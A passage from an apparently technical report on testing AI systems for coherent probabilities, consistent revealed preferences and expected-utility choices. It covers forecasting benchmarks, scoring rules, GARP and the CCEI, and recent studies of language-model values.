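The program also finds contradictions that don't show up when answers are compared two at a time. Suppose a model says an insurance claim has a 50% chance of involving an injury, a 40% chance of involving a lawyer, a 20% chance of involving both and an 80% chance of involving at least one. Any two of these answers are compatible, but all four can't be right, because $1 tickets on "injury" and "lawyer" always pay the same total as $1 tickets on "both" and "at least one". The bettor buys the first pair from the model for 90 cents and sells it the second pair for $1, for a sure profit of 10 cents on four units, or 0.025 per unit.

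Because the theorem works in both directions, a model with an *L* of zero can't fail any other test of coherence on the same answers. In practice, the number of states limits an evaluator to testing small batches. Ten unrelated yes-or-no events have 1,024 possible combinations, and thirty have over a billion.

Incoherent probabilities matter even if nobody bets against the model. Suppose an insurer refers a claim to a specialist when the model gives it at least a 20% chance of being complex. The model gives a 22% chance when asked whether a claim is complex, but an 83% chance when asked whether the same claim is routine, which implies a 17% chance that it is complex. Whether the claim goes to a specialist or to ordinary handling then depends on which question someone asked.

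### Consistency checks for forecasters

The most detailed test of this kind on real forecasting questions comes from Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. They wrote sets of logically related questions, asked language models each question separately, and checked whether the answers fitted together. They used ten checks, including these six (the failing answers are invented):

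| Check | What coherence requires | Answers that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 60% and 50% |
| Paraphrase | The same probability under both wordings | 30% and 45% |
| Consequence | If A implies B, P(A) is at most P(B) | 30% for winning in court, 20% for going to court |
| And/or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 50% + 40%, against 80% + 20% |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 50% × 50%, against 50% |
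| Expected evidence | P(A) is the average of P(A given B) and P(A given not B), weighted by the chance of B and of not B | 80% overall, but 70% given B and 40% given not B |

Their main measure is also the guaranteed profit of someone trading against the model, but the bets are different. A trader who moves the price of an event from *p* to *p*′ earns log *p*′ − log *p* if the event happens, and log(1 − *p*′) − log(1 − *p*) if it doesn't. For answers of 0.6 and 0.5 on the negation check, the best guaranteed profit is about 0.01, and they counted any set of answers that allowed at least that much profit as a failure.

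The logarithm matters most for probabilities near 0 and 1. Suppose a system gives an event a probability of 0.89 and gives 0.01 to the event not happening. These answers miss a total of 1 by 0.10, as 0.6 and 0.5 do in the rain example, so Andrews's measure is 0.05 for both pairs. But the first answer implies an 11% chance that the event won't happen, while the second puts that chance at 1%. The conflict is serious if that chance is the risk of a disaster. The logarithmic measure is about 0.057 for this pair, more than five times as high as for 0.6 and 0.5.

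Paleka and colleagues tested eight models from 2024. OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, failed the negation check on 58% of question pairs drawn from forecasting platforms and 52% of pairs drawn from news articles. These figures are now out of date. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose writer works with an AI forecasting company, reports that current forecasting agents have learned that probabilities must add up to 100%, though they still sometimes misapply probability.

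Paleka and colleagues tested whether a model's consistency predicts its accuracy. If it does, evaluators could use consistency to compare forecasts about 2030 without waiting for the outcomes. The researchers compared each model's inconsistency with its Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, on questions that had resolved after the models' training data ended.

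| Measure | Correlation with error, platform questions | Correlation with error, news questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional check | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Negation check | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Errors on a general-knowledge exam | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The conditional check did very well. The ten checks together did only slightly better than the exam, which has nothing to do with forecasting. However, a second measure of inconsistency, based on sampling error, raised the ten checks' correlations to 0.85 and 0.66. The sample of models was small. Stronger models also tend to be better at everything, so part of the correlation probably reflects general ability.

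Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes the negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence checks. It fails the conditional check, because 50% × 50% is 25%, not 50%. A model that passes only the simpler checks may therefore not know much about the world.

### Calibration and scoring rules

Calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often things happen, is easy to achieve without skill. If 20% of an insurer's claims are complex, a system that assigns every claim a 20% probability of being complex is perfectly calibrated, but it can't help anyone decide which claims to refer. An evaluator therefore needs a score that also rewards a system for distinguishing complex claims from simple ones.

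The two most common scoring rules are the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, and the logarithmic score. Lower scores are better on both. Suppose a system gives a claim a 60% chance of being complex. The Brier score is (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 if the claim is complex and (0 − 0.6)² = 0.36 if it isn't. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the system gave to what happened, so it is −ln 0.6 = 0.51 if the claim is complex and −ln 0.4 = 0.92 if it isn't.

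Here are three systems scored on the same 100 claims, of which 20 are complex:

| System | Its probabilities | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 20% for every claim | 0.160 | 0.500 |
| Calibrated sorter | 60% for 20 claims, of which 12 are complex; 10% for the other 80, of which 8 are complex | 0.120 | 0.395 |
| Overconfident sorter | 90% for the same 20 claims; 1% for the same 80 | 0.144 | 0.573 |

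The calibrated sorter does better on both scores and halves the insurer's cost. A missed complex claim costs the insurer 4, and a needless referral costs 1. With the base-rate system, the insurer's total cost is 80 whether it refers every claim or none. With the calibrated sorter, it refers 20 claims, 8 of them needlessly, and misses 8 complex ones, for a total cost of 8 + 32 = 40.

The overconfident sorter beats the base-rate system on the Brier score but loses on the logarithmic score. The Brier score for a single forecast cannot exceed 1, but the logarithmic score has no upper limit, and a system that gives 0% to something that happens gets an infinite penalty. Most of the sorter's logarithmic penalty comes from the 8 complex claims to which it gave a probability of 1%.

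In 1973 another meteorologist, Allan Murphy, showed how to split the Brier score into parts. It equals the score from always stating the base rate (0.160), minus the gain from sorting cases into groups with different rates (0.040 for both sorters), plus a penalty for miscalibration (zero for the calibrated sorter and about 0.024 for the overconfident one). The split is useful because miscalibration and missing information need different repairs. Someone can correct the overconfident sorter's numbers from its record, but that kind of correction can't give the base-rate system information it lacks.

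Both scores are proper, which means a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating its real probability. For the Brier score, the proof takes one line. If a forecaster believes the probability is *q* but reports *r*, its expected score is:

*q*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *q*)*r*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*r* − *q*)².

The first term doesn't depend on the report, and the second is smallest when *r* = *q*. A forecaster who believes 30% and says 10% adds 0.04 to its expected score. Some sensible-looking scores don't reward honest reporting this way. If the penalty were the absolute difference between the report and the outcome, a forecaster who believed 30% would expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 30% but only 0.30 for reporting 0%, so it would do best to exaggerate.

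Calibration is hard to judge from small samples. If a perfectly calibrated system assigns a probability of 60% to each of 20 claims, and the claims are independent, between 8 and 16 of them will be true about 96% of the time. Finding that 9 out of 20 are true is therefore only weak evidence of miscalibration, whereas 450 out of 1,000 would be conclusive.

### Coherent probabilities that are wrong

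Suppose a fourth system gives each of the 100 claims a 90% chance of being complex and a 10% chance of being routine. These answers are coherent, so the guaranteed loss *L* is zero. But only 20 of the claims are complex, so the system's Brier score is 0.65, far worse than the 0.25 it would get by giving every claim a 50% chance of being complex. A system that gave each claim a 20% chance of being complex and an 83% chance of being routine would be much more useful, even though its answers are incoherent.

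Coherence still has a real connection to accuracy. De Finetti also proved that for any incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set has a lower total Brier score whatever happens. In the rain example, the model gave 0.6 to rain and 0.5 to no rain:

| Answers | Total score if it rains | Total score if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 and 0.50 | 0.410 | 0.610 |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.405 | 0.605 |

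The coherent pair scores better whether or not it rains, but only by 0.005. The guarantee also applies only to the total score. If it rains, lowering the probability of rain from 0.60 to 0.55 makes that forecast worse, and the total improves only because the other forecast gets better. So there is no reason to expect that making a model's answers coherent will make them much more accurate. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to remove contradictions, the forecasts didn't become reliably more accurate.

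### AI forecasters and people in 2026

The largest public records of AI accuracy come from forecasting contests on politics, economics and other news. The usual human standard is the superforecaster, a person with an exceptional record in such contests.

ForecastBench, a continuously updated test, compares AI systems with superforecasters. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for superforecasters. By July 2026 the gap had mostly closed, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, combines several language models with repeated news searches. A test of whether it was as accurate as superforecasters gave a *p*-value of 0.41, and systems from xAI and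 Google DeepMind had values between 0.14 and 0.16. The data therefore don't rule out equal accuracy, but they don't establish it either.

The human predictions used for comparison are also old. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and extrapolates from them. It planned a new round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* calls this a frozen baseline. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the comparison because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute itself says the extrapolation becomes less reliable over time.

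Another objection is that on questions taken from prediction markets, AI systems see the current market price and could do well by copying it. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, counted 527 forecasters on ForecastBench by August 2026. Among those with enough resolved market questions to test, 442 scored worse than the price, and none beat it after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close. Matching superforecasters on these questions may therefore require little more than staying close to the market price.

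Metaculus, a forecasting platform, avoids the old baseline by having people and AI systems answer the same new questions each season. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the scores of a team of the ten best AI systems against ten professional forecasters, where zero means a tie and a negative score means the professionals won:

| Season | AI team's score per question |
|---|---|
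| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer difference is far too small to distinguish from chance. *FutureEval Spring Results* reports a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37 for the spring result, so either side could still have a modest lead. In September an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* notes that other AI systems finished second and fifth. These results make it hard to argue that the best human forecasters are clearly ahead on ordinary questions about the news.

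These results come from the best systems, though. A team of all 274 AI entrants in the summer season scored −12.08. Many of the leaders are also specialised products that use search tools and several models, so their record doesn't carry over to a single model that reads an insurance claim and gives a probability.

There is less evidence on calibration specifically. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a summary of Metaculus's research, reports that correcting AI systems' yes-or-no forecasts from the first half of 2025 with a fitted curve improved their Brier score by 0.016. That improvement is nearly as large as the 0.020 gap between the best model and superforecasters on ForecastBench that autumn, although the questions were different. So miscalibration accounted for a noticeable part of the error at that time. The same summary describes systems that mistook open questions for settled ones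 and gave near-certain answers. In August 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines* still listed overconfidence among the agents' faults.

Decisions often require conditional forecasts, such as what will happen if an insurer sends a claim to a specialist or if a government passes a law. These contests rarely include such questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Nobody has yet shown that newer systems do as well on conditional questions as on ordinary ones.

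Even a perfect conditional forecast may not answer the insurer's question. If adjusters refer the most difficult claims to specialists, those claims will take longer to settle, but the referral may not cause the delay. An evaluator who checked the forecast against past referrals would find it accurate, but the insurer would still be wrong to conclude from it that fewer claims should be referred.

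### How a forecasting test can mislead

*Leaked answers.* Past events are convenient for testing a system because their outcomes are already available, but a language model may have read about them in training. Telling the model to forget them doesn't work. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, *Simulated Ignorance Fails* measured a 52% gap in Brier score when models had to pretend they didn't know the outcome. Search tools can leak answers too, since a page with an early date may include later edits.

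A 2024 claim of superhuman forecasting illustrates the danger. Long Phan and colleagues reported a Brier score of 0.0934 for their system on 177 past questions, compared with 0.0952 for a crowd of people. Critics found that articles published after the cutoff could plausibly have reached the system. The system also beat the crowd only after a calibration correction that the crowd's forecasts didn't get. Without the correction, it scored 0.0999. An informal attempt to repeat the result on other questions failed. Epoch AI points out that ForecastBench prevents contamination from later articles by asking only about events that haven't happened yet.

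*Questions chosen after the fact.* News articles mostly report things that happened, so questions written from them tend to have the answer "yes". Suppose the answer is "yes" to 90% of the questions in a test. A system that assigns every question a probability of 90% gets a Brier score of 0.09, which looks excellent. If it does the same on ordinary questions, where the answer is "yes" only 30% of the time, its score worsens to 0.57. To counter this, Paleka and colleagues changed the people, places or organisations in some of their questions so that more of the answers would be "no".

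The same problem can arise with questions written in advance if the evaluator scores them early. "Will the strike end by December?" can resolve as "yes" in June, but not as "no" until December. An evaluator who scores the test in July therefore sees too many yeses. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* raises a related objection, that the questions resolved so far are mostly short-range.

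Scores from different sets of questions aren't comparable. If only 5% of the events in a test happen, always saying 5% gives a Brier score of about 0.048, so a system that scores 0.10 has done badly. A score of 0.10 would be very good if half the events happened. The evaluator should report the system's score alongside the score from always giving the base rate.

*Probabilities that change with the wording.* o1-mini failed the paraphrase check on more than half of the question pairs. Andrews counts differences between paraphrases as violations of coherence like any other, and they also distort tests of accuracy. Suppose a model gives an insurance claim a 10% chance of being complex under one wording and 30% under another. Whether or not the claim is complex, the Brier score of the average answer, 20%, is 0.01 lower than the average of the two answers' scores. An evaluator who averages over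 wordings will therefore report a better score than an adjuster gets, on average, by asking once. If adjusters will ask only once, the evaluator should score each answer separately.

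## Testing whether preferences are consistent

A system with accurate probabilities can still choose badly if its preferences contradict each other. An evaluator can look for contradictions in the system's revealed preferences, which are the preferences inferred from what it chose over the available alternatives. This doesn't require an answer key, because the evaluator compares the system's choices only with each other.

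### Choices on a budget

Economists usually run this test by giving the chooser a budget and a list of prices, recording what it buys, and repeating this with different prices. Suppose an AI system orders packets of coffee and tea for an office and spends $10 a week.

| Week | Price of coffee | Price of tea | Order | Cost | Cost of the other week's order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2 | $1 | 4 coffee, 2 tea | $10 | $8 |
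| 2 | $1 | $2 | 2 coffee, 4 tea | $10 | $8 |

In week 1, the system could have bought week 2's order and had $2 left over for more coffee or tea. It didn't, so it seems to prefer week 1's order. In week 2, it could have bought week 1's order and had $2 left over, but it didn't, which suggests the opposite preference. If the office always prefers more coffee and tea to less, and its tastes haven't changed, no preferences explain both orders.

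The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) extends this idea to any number of choices. Buying X reveals that X is at least as good as Y if Y would have cost no more at the time. These comparisons also form chains, so if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z. Under GARP, if the choices reveal in this way that X is at least as good as Y, the chooser must never buy Y when X would have cost strictly less. (If X would have cost exactly the same, the chooser may simply be indifferent.)

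The chains matter once there are three or more goods. Here a system buys one unit each of two goods, at three sets of prices:

| Prices of A, B and C | Order | Cost | Cost of the other two orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1, $2, $3 | A and C | $4 | A and B, $3; B and C, $5 |
| $3, $1, $2 | A and B | $4 | B and C, $3; A and C, $5 |
| $2, $3, $1 | B and C | $4 | A and C, $3; A and B, $5 |

Any two of these orders are compatible, but the three together form a cycle, because the system prefers A with C to A with B, A with B to B with C, and B with C to A with C. With only two goods, a cycle always includes a direct contradiction between two choices, so a two-good test can't detect a cycle like this one.

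In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that choices satisfy GARP if and only if some utility function explains them, so that each purchase was the best the budget allowed. To see why the office orders fail, give each order *t* a utility *u*ₜ and a positive number λₜ for the value of an extra dollar that week. For every pair of orders *s* and *t*, these numbers must satisfy:

*u*ₛ ≤ *u*ₜ + λₜ × (cost of order *s* at week *t*'s prices − cost of order *t* at those prices).

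For the office, this gives *u*₂ ≤ *u*₁ − 2λ₁ and *u*₁ ≤ *u*₂ − 2λ₂. Each order would need a lower utility than the other, which is impossible. When choices satisfy GARP, suitable numbers always exist, and a computer can find them by solving the inequalities. But many utility functions usually fit the same choices, so passing the test doesn't reveal exactly what a system prefers.

### Scoring a violation

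GARP is a pass-or-fail test. To measure how severe a failure is, most researchers use Afriat's critical cost efficiency index, or CCEI. The evaluator picks a number *e* between 0 and 1, and treats a purchase as preferred to an alternative only if the alternative would have cost no more than *e* times the amount spent. The index is the highest *e* at which the contradictions disappear.

At *e* = 0.9, the evaluator of the office system counts alternatives that cost up to $9. Both $8 alternatives are strictly below that limit, so the contradiction remains. At *e* = 0.8, the limit is $8 and neither alternative is strictly below it, so the contradiction disappears and the index is 0.8. A system that satisfies GARP scores 1.

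A system can also score 1 while violating GARP, as Andrews points out. Suppose it buys 5 coffee and 5 tea when both cost $1, and 2 coffee and 8 tea when coffee costs $1 and tea $2. At the earlier prices both orders cost $10, so choosing the 5-and-5 order implies that it is at least as good as the other. At the later prices the system spent $18 when the 5-and-5 order would have cost $15, which implies that the 5-and-5 order is worse and so violates GARP. But any *e* below 1, even 0.999, rules out the $10 comparison, so the index is 1. Andrews shows that drawing prices at random from a continuous range avoids the problem, provided the system always spends its whole budget, because exact ties then have probability zero.

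Echenique (2021), in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, argues that it is misleading to describe an index of 0.8 as wasting 20% of the budget, as researchers often do. The description seems right for the office, which could have bought the same goods for $16 instead of $20 by swapping its two orders. But in one of his examples, scaled here to budgets of $10, a consumer buys 4 units of one good and 8 of another at prices of $0.50 and $1, then 10 units of the first and none of the second when the prices are reversed. Swapping those purchases would save $7 out of $20, or 35%, yet the index is still 0.8.

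An index of 0.8 means only that, for some utility function, the consumer could never have done better while spending 20% less. *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (2024) defends the index on this basis and also mentions a psychological interpretation in which consumers can't tell similar bundles apart.

That defence doesn't answer Echenique's other complaint, about using the index to rank people. He imagines two shoppers, Alice and Bob, who each have two conflicting sets of preferences. Under one set they spend 90% of their budget on one good, and under the other they spend 90% on the other. Alice acts on the same set in nine periods out of ten, while Bob alternates. Alice is clearly more consistent, but both have an index of 0.8, because the index measures how bad the contradictions are, not how many there are.

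An evaluator can cover this gap by also counting how many choices must be removed to make the rest consistent. The count is one out of ten for Alice and five for Bob. Economists call this kind of score the Houtman–Maks index. For the office system, it would distinguish one strange order a year from one every other week.

### Language models with budgets

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, gave the budget test to GPT-3.5, now several generations old. In each of 25 rounds, the model divided 100 points between two goods whose prices changed at random. The test had four versions, each with a different pair of goods: two risky assets, money today and money in a month, payments to itself and to a stranger, or meat and tomatoes. They ran each version 100 times, for a total of 10,000 decisions. The model's average index was above 0.997 in all four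 versions, higher than that of the 347 people in a parallel experiment.

Random choices would not produce such a score. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) simulated 100 agents that divided their budgets at random over 25 decisions. They scored significantly lower than each of the study's four language models, which came from the GPT, DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama families. But a program that always spends half its budget on each good has an index of exactly 1, and so does one that always spends everything on the cheaper good. A model could therefore get a near-perfect score in a two-good test by following a rule of thumb, without weighing the goods at all.

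GPT-3.5's consistency also depended on how Chen and colleagues stated the prices. They normally wrote how many units one point would buy. The model's consistency dropped significantly when they instead wrote how many points one unit cost, even though the budgets were identical and shops usually quote prices per unit. The model was also less consistent when it had to pick from 11 options on the budget line instead of naming its own amounts.

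*STEER* (Raman, Amouyal and colleagues, 2024) divides economic rationality into 64 elements, from basic arithmetic and transitivity to strategic reasoning about other players. It tests 49 of them with multiple-choice questions that have one correct answer each and are sorted by difficulty into school-style grades. Of the 14 models tested, GPT-4 Turbo did best, but it did no better than guessing from grade 9 upwards, where it had to find the best response to another player. Models with fewer than 40 billion parameters couldn't reliably beat guessing even across the whole benchmark.

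STEER measures whether a model can recognise the rational answer, but a model could answer questions about transitivity correctly and still violate it in its own choices. The budget test measures those choices directly, and it has no correct answers that a model could recall from its training.

Assigned roles can make a model less consistent. Wen (2025), in *Economic Rationality under Specialization*, extended Chen's work by telling models to act as specialists, such as economists or biotechnology experts. According to Andrews's summary, this substantially reduced compliance with GARP. By contrast, Chen and colleagues found that asking GPT-3.5 to answer as a young child, an elderly person or a college graduate made little difference. Some roles seem to matter and others don't, and a model's general score doesn't show how it will do in a particular role, so a company that plans to deploy a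 model as a claims adjuster should test it in that role.

### Reasoning and the axioms for gambles

Budget tests cover purchases, and most involve no gambles. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested models on the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms behind expected utility. They scored each model by the proportion of its decisions that satisfied the axioms. Across model families and sizes, models that wrote out their reasoning before answering scored higher than models that answered immediately.

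Tak and colleagues also found that reasoning models choose the option with the higher expected payoff unless told otherwise. When Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, had to pick between a gamble and a sure amount, its choice switched sharply where the two had equal expected payoffs. Any agent that always chooses the higher expected payoff satisfies all four axioms. Reasoning may therefore have helped models satisfy the axioms by giving them room to do arithmetic, without making their preferences any more settled.

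Their combined score also covers continuity. No finite set of choices can strictly violate continuity, so that part of the score depends on how the test defines a failure. Maximising the expected payoff is a poor default for a principal who dislikes risk, such as Kate when she was choosing a restaurant.

Tak and colleagues then tried to change the models' emotional state. In one method, they described an emotion in the prompt and asked the model to adopt it. Compliance with the axioms fell only modestly, but models prompted to adopt mild fear never chose to gamble. A model can be about as consistent under two prompts and still make very different choices, so consistency within one test is weak evidence that the same preferences will appear in the next.

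### The dispute over stable values

The best-known evidence that models have stable values comes from *Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues. They asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a sum of money or a state passing a minimum-wage law. They gave each outcome a utility, so that the difference between two utilities predicted the model's choice. The models' preferences were largely transitive and stable over repeated questions, and larger models were more coherent. In *Incoherent Values?* (2026), Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar tested this conclusion on outcomes from the same set and disagreed with it.

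They first argue that fitting utilities to a fixed list of choices is too easy a test, though a model whose strict preferences form a cycle would still fail it. Utilities that fit one list may not predict what a model will do when an outcome on the list gets slightly better or worse, and a person with real values should be predictable in that way. For example, someone who would choose a decent generator over a week's holiday should also choose an excellent generator over the holiday.

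Ajayi and colleagues took 100 outcomes and had Claude Opus 4.6 rewrite each one at seven levels, from least to most desirable, with the original in the middle. They compared every level with the same 30 unrelated statements. Each comparison had 20 trials, half of them with the two options in reverse order. For each series and each statement, this gave seven win rates, *p*₁ to *p*₇, which were the shares of trials in which the model preferred that level to the statement. The model passed if its win rate never fell as the outcome improved:

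*p*₁ ≤ *p*₂ ≤ … ≤ *p*₇.

With 100 series and 30 statements, each model produced 3,000 of these curves. Its monotonicity score is the percentage that passed. The researchers also tested each curve for a statistically significant upward trend, which allows for small dips. These are the scores for the six models that they ran both with and without reasoning:

| Model | Monotonic, without reasoning | Monotonic, with reasoning | Upward trend, without reasoning | Upward trend, with reasoning |
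|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

The models had little trouble ranking the levels themselves. When GPT-5.4 without reasoning chose directly between two levels of the same outcome, it picked the better one 99% of the time. This makes a dip in its curves more serious, because the dip can reveal a cycle in its preferences. For example, the model might prefer level 5 to level 4, level 4 to a holiday, and the holiday to level 5. Those preferences form a cycle whatever the researchers intended the levels to mean.

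Ajayi and colleagues conclude that even the best models are significantly incoherent, that coherence doesn't increase with model size, and that reasoning improves it. The study's design supports some of these conclusions much better than others.

### How far the monotonicity scores can be trusted

The score treats all drops alike. A model fails if it chooses the outcome in 10 of 20 trials at level 4 and 9 of 20 at level 5, and it also fails if it goes from 20 to 0. Suppose trials are independent and a model's real chance of choosing the outcome rises from 50% to 60% between two levels. With 20 trials at each level, the results will still show a drop about one time in five, and every curve has six steps where this can happen.

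The researchers report that most win rates were close to 0 or 1, which suggests that many of the dips were large. But the trials weren't independent, because the researchers used a setting that makes a model give nearly the same answer every time. The 20 trials may therefore provide only slightly more information than two, one for each order of the options. The paper describes a resampling test and a count of statistically significant reversals that could separate noise from real contradictions, but it doesn't report their results.

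A more serious flaw is that flat curves pass the test. A model that always answered "A" would choose each option in exactly half the trials at every level, because the researchers put each option first half the time, and it would score 100%. Flat curves provide no evidence of coherence, although a good model can produce them, since a slightly better generator shouldn't change a choice between the generator and saving a thousand lives.

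This weakens the finding about reasoning. Reasoning reduced the share of curves with an upward trend in all six models. Monotonicity scores rose in five of them, but perhaps partly because more of their curves went flat. In the sixth, GLM-4.5, the monotonicity score fell too. The GPT-5.4 models, which showed the largest gains, could also use only 150 to 200 tokens (short pieces of text) per answer when reasoning, compared with 3,000 for the others. The researchers excluded replies without a readable answer, so if the limit cut off the harder cases, the models would look more consistent in the cases that remained.

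The results also depend on the quality of the series. Another model, GPT-5.5, checked whether each step in the original 146 series changed only the intended property. Only 9 series passed at every step, 22 clearly failed, and the other 115 were inconclusive. The researchers kept the inconclusive ones, so at least 91 of the final 100 series were not confirmed to pass. Their best defence is that a model's own ranking of the levels is enough to create a contradiction, even if a step changes two things at once. But this applies only where the model ranked all seven levels as intended, and Nemotron with reasoning did so consistently in only 20 of the 100 series. A fairer score would use only the series that each model ranked without error.

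There is little evidence on whether larger models are more coherent. GPT-5.4 scored lower than its Mini version, which counts against a simple rule that they are, but this is only one family of three models. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, scored 60.0%, about the same as GPT-5.4 with reasoning, although it made far more mistakes when ranking the levels directly. Small models may be surprisingly coherent, or the score may partly measure something other than coherence.

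The paper also reports that models were least consistent about religion and personal freedom and suggests that they had absorbed people's disagreements on these subjects. But it included only one series about religion and three about personal freedom.

In 95% of the experiment's combinations of model and series, the level of an outcome helped predict choices that the researchers had held back, so the models weren't answering at random. But many of their choices changed in ways that a single ranking of outcomes wouldn't allow. This is a good reason not to treat utilities fitted to one list as a model's values, though the scores don't measure how incoherent GPT-5.4 is.

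A better test would count cycles directly. The evaluator could look for cases where a model prefers level 5 to level 4, chooses level 4 over the holiday in at least 18 of 20 trials, and chooses the holiday over level 5 at least as often. Varying the wording between trials would make the repetitions informative. The evaluator should report the number of cycles as a share of the cases where one could have occurred. This would exclude the flat curves.

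### Whether models have preferences to test

These tests all assume that it makes sense to look for preferences in a language model. Andrews acknowledges that some researchers, including Tan and colleagues in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2025), dispute that rational-choice theory is the right foundation for describing such systems. Ajayi and colleagues describe one sceptical view, that a model is a system for producing text that can play any of billions of characters and has no values of its own. If so, its answer to a question about generators would show only which character the prompt brought out.

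The best reply is that GARP and Afriat's theorem, like the expected-utility rule, apply to choices regardless of what produces them. The office in the coffee example paid $20 for goods it could have bought for $16, and it lost $4 whether or not the system that placed the orders wanted anything. If the model is playing a character, the evaluator can keep the character constant and test its choices, since the character is what the office is using.

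Some sensible systems fail the tests because they follow rules instead of ranking outcomes. Suppose a company tells its travel assistant never to book the most expensive flight. If the fares are $300 and $500, the assistant books the $300 flight. If there is also a $900 flight, the assistant may book the $500 one because its hours are better. The assistant followed the company's rule both times, but its choices imply that it preferred the $300 flight to the $500 one in the first case and the reverse in the second.

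The evaluator can remove this contradiction by treating "a $500 flight that was the most expensive on the list" as a different outcome from "a $500 flight that wasn't". But as with Allais's lotteries, if outcomes could be redescribed without limit, any choices would count as consistent, so the company has to say beforehand which differences matter to it. If it wants to avoid appearing extravagant, the assistant is consistent. If it cares only about fares and flight times, the rule is a bad way to pursue those aims, and the test has correctly found a problem with the rule.

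This reply justifies testing a system in a particular job, but not drawing conclusions about what the model itself values. Ajayi and colleagues gave models no role when asking which state of the world they preferred, and nobody gained or lost from the answers. To claim that a model has values of its own, a researcher would have to show that its choices are consistent across roles, wordings and real tasks. The fearful models that refused every gamble are evidence against this consistency, at least for attitudes to risk.

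## Testing whether choices follow from beliefs and preferences

Suppose an AI system gives an insurance claim a 22% chance of being complex and a 78% chance of being routine. When asked about costs in other prompts, it consistently treats a missed complex claim as four times as bad as a needless referral. It therefore passes the separate tests of beliefs and preferences. But it sends the claim to ordinary handling, even though a referral has the lower expected cost by its own numbers.

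The separate tests miss this mistake because neither compares a probability with a choice that depends on it. A language model can easily make the mistake because it answers each prompt separately, so the 22% in one answer doesn't have to influence the next. To catch it, an evaluator has to test beliefs and choices together. The methods for doing this differ in what they assume about the system's preferences and in whether they need real outcomes.

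### Bets on the weather

*Savage in the Market* (Echenique and Saito, 2015) shows how to test for SEU from purchases alone, without asking for any probabilities. The procedure is the same as in the budget tests, except that each good is a ticket that pays $1 in one state of the world.

Here a system makes two purchases for the same day, having learned nothing new in between:

| Purchase | Price of a rain ticket | Price of a dry ticket | Rain tickets bought | Dry tickets bought | Total cost |
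|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60¢ | 40¢ | 20 | 10 | $16 |
| 2 | 40¢ | 60¢ | 25 | 50 | $40 |

These orders pass the budget test. The system could have afforded the first order when it placed the second, but it couldn't have afforded the second when it placed the first, so its choices don't contradict each other. However, no single probability of rain explains both orders.

In the first purchase, the system bought more rain tickets than dry ones, although rain tickets cost 1.5 times as much. If it is risk-averse, an extra dollar is worth no more to it in rain, when it will have more money, than in dry weather. It would therefore buy this way only if it considered rain at least 1.5 times as likely as dry weather, a probability of at least 60%. By the same reasoning, the second purchase implies that it considered rain at most 40% likely.

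Echenique and Saito extend this argument to any number of states and purchases. If a purchase is the best one available, then for every ticket bought:

probability of the state × value of an extra dollar in that state = λ × price of the ticket.

Here λ is a number that stays the same within a purchase. The evaluator knows the prices and payoffs but not the probabilities, the value of an extra dollar or λ. The evaluator can still test the choices by comparing payoffs in pairs, with the larger payoff first in each pair, and choosing the pairs so that each state and each purchase comes first as often as it comes second. Multiplying the price ratios for these pairs cancels the probabilities and the λs. The product can't exceed 1, because an extra dollar is worth no more where the payoff is larger.

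In the example, the pairs are 20 against 10 in the first purchase and 50 against 25 in the second. The price ratio is 60/40 in both cases, and the product of the two ratios is 2.25, so the system fails. Echenique and Saito prove that a set of purchases passes every comparison of this kind if and only if one set of probabilities and one risk-averse utility function explain all the purchases. A computer can efficiently check whether a set passes.

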